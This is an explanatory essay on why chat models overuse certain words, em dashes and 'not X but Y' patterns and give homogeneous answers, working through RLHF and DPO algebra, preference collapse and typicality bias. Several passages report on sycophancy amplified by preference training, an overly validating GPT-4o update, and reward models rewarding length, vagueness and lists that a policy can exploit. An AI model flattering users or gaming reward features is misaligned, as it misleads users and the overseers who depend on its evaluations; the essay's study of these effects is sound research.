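# Why chat models write the way they do: training feedback or readers' preferences

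## The habits to be explained and how a chat model is trained

Chat models are language models that a company has trained to answer requests; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their writing has habits that many readers recognise at once and say they dislike. The models overuse certain words, reject one idea to put forward another ("not X but Y"), and add headings and bullet points to short answers. They also give much the same slogan or bedtime story to everyone who asks for one. Researchers disagree about whether these habits come from the way companies train the models on people's feedback, from what readers want, or from somewhere else in the process.

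Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using one-line requests that specified no theme or setting. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories, and a character named Elias in 26.5%. One story, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, opens on a lighthouse that "did not guide ships; it signaled to the stars". Its keeper, Elias, is "a man composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears", and every night he climbs to the lamp room to tend a captured nebula. The passage is harmless on its own, and some readers would enjoy it.

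Those percentages combine two facts that need separate explanations. A *stylistic tic* is a word, phrase or format that a model uses far more often than people do in comparable writing. For example, "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. *Homogeneity* is similarity among answers, either from one model asked repeatedly or across different models. Because a tic is a shift in an average, finding one requires human writing for comparison. Homogeneity is a loss of variation that can be seen in the models' answers alone, though we would also want people's answers to the same request before calling it excessive.

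### Tics and how researchers measure them

The most famous habits involve single words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) wanted a list of such words that did not depend on anyone's impressions. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that were more common in 2024 than in 2020, before chat models were in wide use. About 7,300 words showed a statistically significant increase. Some increases had obvious causes ("omicron", for instance), so they went through the words with the steepest increases, removed those that world events or scientific advances could explain, and stopped when they had 50.

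An unexplained rise in a word's use can have nothing to do with AI. The use of "mash", for example, rose tenfold. So Juzek and Ward also took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, then write a new abstract from the summary. They found that 21 of the 50 words were significantly more common in the ChatGPT-3.5 versions than in the originals. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed, "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2, and "intricate" from 6.2 to 44.2. In ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, "delves" occurred 183 times per million words.

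Lists of the words chat models overuse go out of date. When Juzek and Ward repeated their analysis with a later model, GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 per million words while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) ran 18 newer models through 112 everyday writing tasks and compared the results with emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace chat from before ChatGPT. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did. But the models used em dashes far more often, averaging between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, compared with at most 0.041 in any of the human collections.

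Some of that gap may come from keyboards and the age of the human texts. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) makes a comparison within one genre, medical preprints on the server medRxiv. Adjusted for length, em dashes in the preprints' Discussion sections rose 3.3-fold after chat models arrived. They rose less in the Results sections, whereas a new word processor should have affected both sections equally. These preprints show what scientists now publish, so they are only indirect evidence of what models write.

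Chat models also add headers, bullet points and bold type that users didn't ask for. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) conjectures that the em dash is a remnant of this habit, the one piece of visible structure left when a user asks for plain prose. Users' complaints also change as models change. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed public comment up to October 2026 and found users objecting to dense wording and strained terminology in some new releases and praising others for clearer prose. Comparable measurements for those releases were scarce.

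Sentence patterns are harder to count than words, because a pattern may serve a purpose. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the journalist Alex Mahadevan gives an example of the kind that annoys editors: "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution." Rhetoricians call a speaker's correction of what he has just said epanorthosis, and Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) measured it in seven genres. The model texts came from three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, and the prompts never mentioned the figure of speech. The table gives the number of sentences in the "not X but Y" family per 10,000 words.

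| Genre | Human writing | Claude models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

On these figures, the models overuse the pattern in speeches and underuse it in informal answers, but the evidence is thin. Each model figure rests on 17 to 28 passages of a few hundred words. Only the gaps in speeches and informal answers are statistically significant by the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven tests run. The counting software may also inflate the human figures. In a separate Italian trial, 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. If the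 English version errs the same way, the human figures are much too high. The excess in speeches would then be far larger than 2.2, and the shortfall in informal answers would nearly vanish.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a reference collection of human writing. The researchers then judged whether the context called for each use. "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without fixing the problem. It is unneeded if nobody had mentioned the CPU, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Of 307 uses by models, 45.9% were needed, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were wrong. Of 33 human uses, 63.6% were needed and 33.3% were unneeded.

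A language model did the labelling, with an audit afterwards, and 33 is a small number. Still, the result helps clarify what counts as a tic. People also make idle corrections, so no single one is a sign of a tic, and a raw count cannot separate idle corrections from useful ones. Wu and colleagues account for this by defining a verbal tic as a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The correction in the lighthouse sentence seems to meet such a need, since readers do expect a lighthouse to guide ships.

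### Answers that resemble one another

Character names give the simplest measure of homogeneity. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages, some under ordinary prompts and the rest under various remedies. They asked how likely it is that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name *i* occurs cᵢ times among N characters, that probability is

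Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Under ordinary prompts it averages 7.3%, about what one would get by choosing every character's name at random from a list of 14. The most common name is given to more than a fifth of all characters. Popularity among real parents does not explain this. In French, the top name, Leo, is also the most common in the birth register, but 16.6% of the invented characters have it, compared with 0.7% of babies.

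The standard reference on similarity between whole answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some overlaps were word for word, as when two versions of Alibaba's Qwen were asked for a motto for a self-help page and both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

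In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. The original study's baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity score of around 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

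The same critique includes an example of models writing alike, in which 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models used a river. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and neither team collected metaphors from people, who have also long compared time to a river.

Tics and homogeneity can occur separately, as Roongta and colleagues show most clearly. All 18 of their models used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts did. Yet when the team ran each task up to ten times, the models often began their responses to the same task with the same five words. On a scale from 0 (no repeated openings) to 100 (always the same opening), they ranged from 24.8 to 91.2. Mistral Large scored highest, though its variety of vocabulary was average. Its score fell only to 90.0 when the scorer ignored salutations and headings, so these explain little of the repetition.

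### From base model to chat model

Training begins with a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It continues whatever text it receives in the same style. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if completing an exam paper. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it on example answers, written by people or other models, so that it responds like an assistant.

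The next stage of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting people's judgements, fitting a model of those judgements, and training the chat model to score highly on it.

The judgements come from *raters*, people paid to judge answers for training. A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. These pairs and marks are the *preference data*. Casper and colleagues note that roughly half of the raters OpenAI reported using for an early system were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Payment per item gives raters a reason to hurry.

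No company can ask a rater about every answer a model might give, so it trains a *reward model* on the preference data to give any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A as a reply to x. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that A is preferred. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 55% when A leads by 0.2, and about 73% when A leads by 1. Training adjusts r until the probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

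The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a high score means just that an answer is likely to beat the alternatives. The score is also a single number, and *Lecture 8* of the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF points out that it has to cover helpfulness, honesty and much else. If the winning answer was both more accurate and longer, the score does not show which of those qualities made it win.

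The third step trains the chat model itself. In this setting it goes by the name of *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers, written π. In the form that *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and many other papers give, with the letters changed slightly, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, where E is the average over prompts x from the training set and the policy's answers y. π₀ is the starting model, usually the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. For a given prompt, it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's answers, where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The objective also averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities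 to answers, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave.

The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gave a certain answer once in a hundred tries and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is β times the divergence, so it is 0.46 points of reward when β is 0.1 and 0.046 points when β is 0.01. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to reach a high score.

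*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and in that solution an answer's score depends on how much likelier the trained policy makes it than the starting model did. One can therefore put β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) into the Bradley–Terry formula in the place of r(x, y). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), goes through the derivation. For a pair in which the rater chose A over B, training minimises

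−log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

In practice, this makes A more probable relative to B than it was before training. Here, *preference training* refers to both RLHF and DPO, since both learn from the same preference labels.

Lambert also prints two answers that an open model, Tülu 3, gave to the same question, one before DPO and one after. The version before DPO wrote four plain paragraphs. The version after DPO conveyed similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings. One pair of answers is weak evidence, and identifying the stage at which the style appears requires a separate test.

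Many recent models also learn from *verifiable rewards*. Reinforcement learning works as before, but the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Raters' tastes don't affect this reward, and if the check covers only the final answer, neither does the prose around it.

### Four meanings of "what users prefer"

Much of the dispute depends on what people prefer, but "prefer" can mean at least four things. A style may do well on one of them and badly on another.

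The narrowest kind of preference is a choice between two answers, which is what preference data record. The choice doesn't show whether either answer was good, or how they compare with a third answer that wasn't offered. Pooling many people's choices also hides how much those people differ. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 voters on a public site for comparing models. The correlation between an individual voter's ranking and the pooled ranking averaged 0.04 with one scoring method and 0.43 with another.

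A rating in the moment is a score someone gives a single answer just after reading it. Somebody can choose answer A over answer B and still give both a low score. Jiang and colleagues collected both ratings and choices, 31,250 human judgements in all, with 25 people judging each item. When people had to choose between two answers to an open-ended request, they often disagreed.

A considered judgement is what a person would hold after time to think, check the facts and see how the advice turned out. In experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026, Wu and colleagues found that advice taking the participants' side in a personal conflict left them surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the quarrel. Participants still rated the validating assistants higher. A person might well give such advice a high mark on the spot and withdraw the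 mark after learning its effects.

Satisfaction after months of use depends on everything a person has read from the model in that time. A rater comparing one pair of answers cannot see that the model's answers are homogeneous, for example that the same lighthouse keeper appeared yesterday, and cannot recognize a tic without already knowing it from elsewhere. Early signals can mislead even over a shorter span. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it overly validating. According to Wu and colleagues, the company's standard evaluations and preference signals had not detected the problem, and it withdrew the update.

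The four explanations below differ on which of these preferences, if any, the style satisfies. The first is that preference training turns slight or accidental leanings in the reward into strong habits that users never asked for. The second is that people do choose this style when they compare answers, but tire of it because they meet it everywhere. The third is that the habits come from the source texts, both the documents used to train the base model and the example answers used in SFT. The fourth is that the style can drift during training on tasks with checkable answers, because the reward doesn't depend on how the prose is written.

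## The case for training feedback: how a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Raters seldom feel strongly about style. If two answers differ only in that one has an em dash, raters will choose each about half the time. But when a model is trained on many such choices, the RLHF objective can turn a slight preference for em dashes into a much stronger one. The reasons take only a little algebra to explain.

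### What the objective asks for

For a single prompt, we can drop x from the notation and write the objective as

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sums run over every possible answer. Since r(y) is the same thing as β log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Call their actual sum Z, and define

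π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ). Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Comparing two answers removes Z. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the gap between their scores ln( p / (1 − p) ), and so

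π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Training multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this for both RLHF and DPO. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the power between 10 and 100.

Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers have some feature, such as an em dash or the word "intricate", and raters choose an answer with the feature over one without it 52.4% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

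| β | Odds of the feature multiplied by | Share of answers with the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 26.4% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 86.5% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 99.9% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. No rater asked for 86.5% of answers to have the feature, and the preference data include no question about how often it should appear.

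In experiments, preference training has picked up leanings like this. *BA-DPO* (2026) added signatures to the answers in a preference dataset and biased the annotators' choices towards some groups of names. The starting model signed with each group equally often, so any lean in the trained model had to come from the preference stage. The paper also used a dataset with real annotators, whose biases concerned length and formatting. DPO picked up the bias in every setting and with every model tested. These results support the direction of the effect, but the sizes in the table depend on further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

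### Where the arithmetic can fail

The calculation treats answers with and without the feature as otherwise equal. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens then. Their subject is the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong, but the theorem covers any feature. Let g be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Under ideal training the feature's share changes by

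Cov( g, e^(r/β) ) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. The feature spreads if answers that have it get a higher average value of e^(r/β), which isn't the same as winning most comparisons. When β is small, a few answers with very high scores can dominate that average.

Training can make a feature rare even when raters slightly prefer it, as a made-up case shows. Suppose every answer with an em dash scores 0.1, while 95% of the answers without one score 0 and the other 5%, the excellent ones, score 1. Raters who compare a random answer of each kind will choose the em dash about 51% of the time. But at β = 0.1, the average of e^(r/β) is 2.7 for answers with an em dash and about 1,100 for answers without. Training shifts probability toward the few excellent answers, and the em dash falls from 5% of answers to about one in 7,700. If the excellent answers had been the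 ones with em dashes, the em dash would have become nearly universal, even if raters were indifferent to it or mildly disliked it. I think this case matters more for style than the simpler one in the table, because a habit can spread just by occurring in answers that raters liked for other reasons.

The same theorem implies that optimisation cannot change how often a feature appears if the starting model always or never uses it, because there is no variation to select from. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result without the KL penalty for "best-of-N" sampling, which draws several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, learned rewards often favoured agreeing with the user, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

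Another assumption concerns units. The optimal policy depends only on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table is right if the scores are on the scale that the Bradley–Terry fit produces. If a developer rescales them before the reinforcement learning, a published β of 0.05 no longer tells us how much a 52.4% preference will grow. (Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt is harmless, since it cancels.)

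Finally, π* is where training would end if it ran to the optimum with a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Real training approximates it at best, and developers may stop early. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) report experiments suggesting that the shortfall can be large. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B with standard RLHF at several values of β and recorded the entropy of its answers, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 should raise the raters' odds to the tenth power. The entropy fell, as predicted, but only from 1.05 to 0.92. The table therefore shows where the objective pushes a model, and a real model may stop well short of that.

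### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that training can exaggerate raters' preferences even when the reward model has learned them exactly, so a better reward model would not fix the problem. Suppose the prompt asks for a drink recommendation, 70% of raters prefer the answer "coffee" and 30% prefer "tea", and the starting model gives each answer half the time. With an exact reward model and β = 1, the trained policy recommends coffee 70% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 7/3 to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1, and it recommends coffee 99.98% of the time. The training objective has turned a 70% majority into near-unanimity, an outcome the paper calls *preference collapse*.

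Setting β to 1 matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model is evenly split between the two answers. If the starting model had recommended coffee only 10% of the time, the trained policy would do so about 21% of the time, still far below the raters' 70%. A starting model that gives one answer nearly every time will keep doing so whatever the raters prefer. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their starting models, the probability of one relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one.

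Even with the KL penalty, the optimal policy can make an answer very rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this policy gives some probability to everything the starting model could do, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. The probability of tea can be above zero and still so low that a user who asks for a drink once a day would wait about 13 years for it.

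More data won't help preference training either, although it can help SFT. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its example answers, including their variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four produced matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did in the survey data. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. The formula for π*, by contrast, already assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more comparisons only brings the policy closer to π*, which is itself too narrow.

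Whether the target is "too narrow" depends on the question. If 70% of raters pick the right answer to a sum and 30% pick a wrong one, we want the model to be right every time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset. Much of that disagreement is thought to be random error, which exaggerating the majority helps to remove. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the split among raters only where no single answer is correct, which is mostly the case for style. But a single β applies to both kinds of question.

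Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to word choice. They say raters will be split almost evenly between two synonyms, yet the optimal policy will "choose one of the words nearly all of the time". They connect this to the words that suddenly became common in academic papers after ChatGPT. The claim holds at the bottom of their range for β. If the model starts out equally likely to use either word and raters prefer one 52.4% of the time, the favoured synonym reaches 99.99% at β = 0.01 but only 72% at β = 0.1. If raters are split exactly evenly, the odds don't change. Whether the effect accounts for a given word therefore depends on numbers that companies rarely publish.

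### Would a different penalty help?

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. The KL penalty is the sum of two terms, since

−KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

where H is the entropy. The entropy term favours variety, and the other term favours answers that the starting model found likely. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because one number, β, sets the strength of both, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also tying the policy more closely to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the blame on maximising expected reward, with the KL term merely opposing the pressure. The algebra is on the second side, as far as the origin of the pressure goes. With no penalty at all, Xiao and colleagues note, even a 51% to 49% preference ends with the model giving the majority's answer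 every time. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the usual penalty is a clumsy way of resisting it.

The penalty in RLHF is the "reverse" KL divergence, which has a reputation for pushing a model towards a few outputs. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proposed replacing it with other f-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. The family includes the "forward" KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. Xiao and colleagues answer that the optimal policy is still the starting probability times some increasing function of the reward, and that only this function changes with the divergence. The starting model's biases therefore carry over, and the match at β = 1 with an even start is lost.

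The size of the distortion can change a good deal, though. For forward KL, the optimal policy is π₀(y) β / (λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the coffee example with β = 0.1, this formula puts coffee at about 94% instead of 99.98%, which is closer to 70% but still well above it.

In experiments reported in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DPO with forward KL kept more entropy but earned lower rewards, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence matched reverse KL's rewards with more diversity. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that when the penalty is weak, both directions of KL tend to set a target concentrated on few answers. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, are more hopeful and call the right divergence a powerful tool for keeping models diverse. However,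 they worked on verifiable rewards, where several solutions can be equally correct and there is no disagreement among raters to preserve.

Xiao and colleagues instead ask what penalty would make the policy reproduce the raters' split exactly. The condition turns out to be a differential equation, and apart from terms that make no difference its solution is −log π(y). The new objective is the average of

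r(y) − log π(y)

which is the expected reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. Its optimum is proportional to e^(r(y)), so 70/30 stays 70/30 whatever the starting model was like.

Removing the starting model from the objective also removes what kept the text readable. Meaningless strings of words far outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model was not trained to score them. When the team trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its perplexity (roughly, how many equally likely options the model has for each next piece of text) was 2,344, against about 7 under standard RLHF. So they restricted the matching term to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept a KL-style penalty for everything else.

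The restricted version partly works. On Llama-2-7B, the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), and the answers' entropy was lower than under standard RLHF, 0.79 against 1.05. A policy can therefore agree better with the reward model about pairs of answers without writing more varied ones. It will also reproduce any bias the raters have.

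### Typicality bias

The argument so far applies to any slight preference raters might have. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would affect almost every prompt: raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper calls this *typicality bias*. (Its title refers to its remedy, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities.) Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, which would explain such a bias.

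To put it into the mathematics, one needs a measure of how conventional a text is. Since base models learn from human writing, the probability that one gives to an answer is a reasonable stand-in. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

where u is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a noise term, which cancels. Putting this reward into the formula for π* turns e^(r/β) into e^(u/β) times π₀(y)^(α/β), and the starting probability was already there once. So

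π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among answers of equal quality the last factor is the same for all, and what remains is the starting distribution raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose three equally good phrasings have starting probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and α is twice β, which makes the power 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Rescaled, they come to about 78, 17 and 5%. The commonest phrasing has taken over without being any better than the others.

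This is an attractive explanation of why different companies' models give similar answers. A request for a joke about coffee has many acceptable answers and no best one, so a slight preference for the familiar can decide which one a model gives. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all responded with the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged. If the companies' base models learned from similar documents, their most likely answers would have been similar from the start, and sharpening each model separately would make them more alike even if no company copied another's answers.

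#### How strong is the bias?

The main estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two large base models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using the other, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference between its typicality and the other answer's went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

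They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, with the lowest figures, 51.6 to 56.4%, for summaries judged by people. GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so its result isn't evidence about human psychology, but models trained on it would still inherit the bias.

I'm convinced that the correlation exists, but less convinced by its interpretation. Matching answers on correctness doesn't control for quality. A correct answer can still be clumsy, badly organised or partly off-topic, and a base model would probably find such an answer less predictable. Some of the estimated α would then be a reasonable preference for competent writing, which belongs in u. The four extra datasets don't control for quality at all.

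A technical difference between the regression and the theorem matters more for the size of the effect. The regression uses the *average* log-probability per token, while the theorem uses the *sum* over the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the sum is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 on the first scale is 0.0057 on the second. The table shows what happens to the three phrasings if we treat each as a complete answer and assume they are equally long.

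| How α = 0.57 enters the formula | β | Power | Resulting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used directly | 0.1 | 6.7 | 97%, 3%, 0.2% |
| Converted for 100-token answers | 0.1 | 1.06 | 51%, 30%, 19% |
| Converted for 100-token answers | 0.01 | 1.57 | 59%, 27%, 14% |
| Converted for 20-token answers | 0.01 | 3.85 | 86%, 12%, 3% |

The estimate implies near-total collapse if used directly. After conversion, it implies almost no effect on a paragraph at β = 0.1 and a strong effect on a one-line joke at β = 0.01. The converted rows aren't predictions either, because the raters' bias may not scale with length in this way. But they suggest that typicality bias should be strongest for very short answers, such as jokes, names and slogans, and that it may not be enough to explain sameness in longer ones.

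In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested the theory's central prediction, that preference training makes writing more typical. They collected very short stories from two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, and measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family. DPO didn't make them more predictable. For OLMo-2, surprise per token was 9.2% below its base model's level before DPO and 7.0% below it afterwards; for Zephyr, the figures were 24.9% and 24.0%. However, the stories did become more familiar to their own family's trained model after DPO, relative to its base model. To me this looks more like a move towards the family's own style than towards text that anyone would find conventional. The study used only ten prompts and two small models, so it doesn't refute the theory, but the result isn't what the theory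 would lead one to expect.

#### Words that were never typical

Even at full strength, typicality bias can't change the order of the probabilities, because the formula only raises them to a power. If a starting model writes "explore" 99% of the time and "delve" 1% of the time, a power of 3 reduces "delve" to about 0.0001%. Typicality bias should therefore make rare words rarer. Yet "delves", which was rare in biomedical abstracts before chat models, was hundreds of times as common in the ones ChatGPT-3.5 wrote.

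The theory can still work in special cases, because it depends on how probable a word is for the starting model at that point in the text, which may have little to do with how common the word is in general. Suppose "delve" has a 10% chance in some sentence and eighteen other verbs have 5% each. No reader would call "delve" the typical choice, but it is the most likely single word, and at power 3 its share rises to 31%. This requires the starting model to favour the word already, and typicality bias can't explain why it would.

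Characters' names divide in the same way. Sharpening could make a name that is already popular with parents, such as Leo in France, ubiquitous. Elara is harder to explain this way. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that it is characteristic of Google's Gemma models, while other models tend to use Elias, and they list such names among the phrasings that occur orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. Raters' familiarity with ordinary names is unlikely to explain why they would favour Elara, or why different companies' models favour different names. Either the starting model already tended to use the name, or something in the reward favoured answers that contained it.

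## The case for training feedback: how reward models favour accidental features and the habit spreads

The name Elara could have become common in Gemma's stories even if no rater liked it. Training a reward model gives credit to any feature that helps predict which answer raters preferred, including features that merely accompany good writing.

A made-up case shows how a list could earn credit this way. Suppose half of all answers are thorough and half are careless, and 60% of the thorough ones contain a list, against 40% of the careless ones. Raters ignore lists. They choose a thorough answer over a careless one nine times in ten, and choose at random when both answers are of the same kind. In pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer wins 58% of the time. A reward model that detected thoroughness perfectly would give lists no credit, while one that couldn't detect it at all would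 score the answer with a list 0.32 points higher. Lists are easier to detect than thoroughness, so a real reward model probably falls somewhere between. With a gap of 0.32 and β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a list by about 25.

A list is a reasonable sign of care in answers like those in the preference data. It becomes unreliable once the policy trains on a reward that favours lists, because the policy can then put them into careless answers too. Some reward models do seem to rely heavily on such signs. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models performed close to chance in a hard setting that controls for style.

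### Pairs that differ in one feature

Ordinary preference data can't show which feature a reward model responds to, since long answers also tend to have more lists and more detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting also changes a text in other ways, and comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed those changes with the effect of the feature.

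They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Their example of jargon rewrites a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight with terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". They used 100 questions for each feature. Four open reward models scored the pairs of answers. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided.

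The reward models favoured longer and vaguer versions, which people mostly didn't want. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. The people were three of the paper's authors, because most of the questions were about research on language processing.

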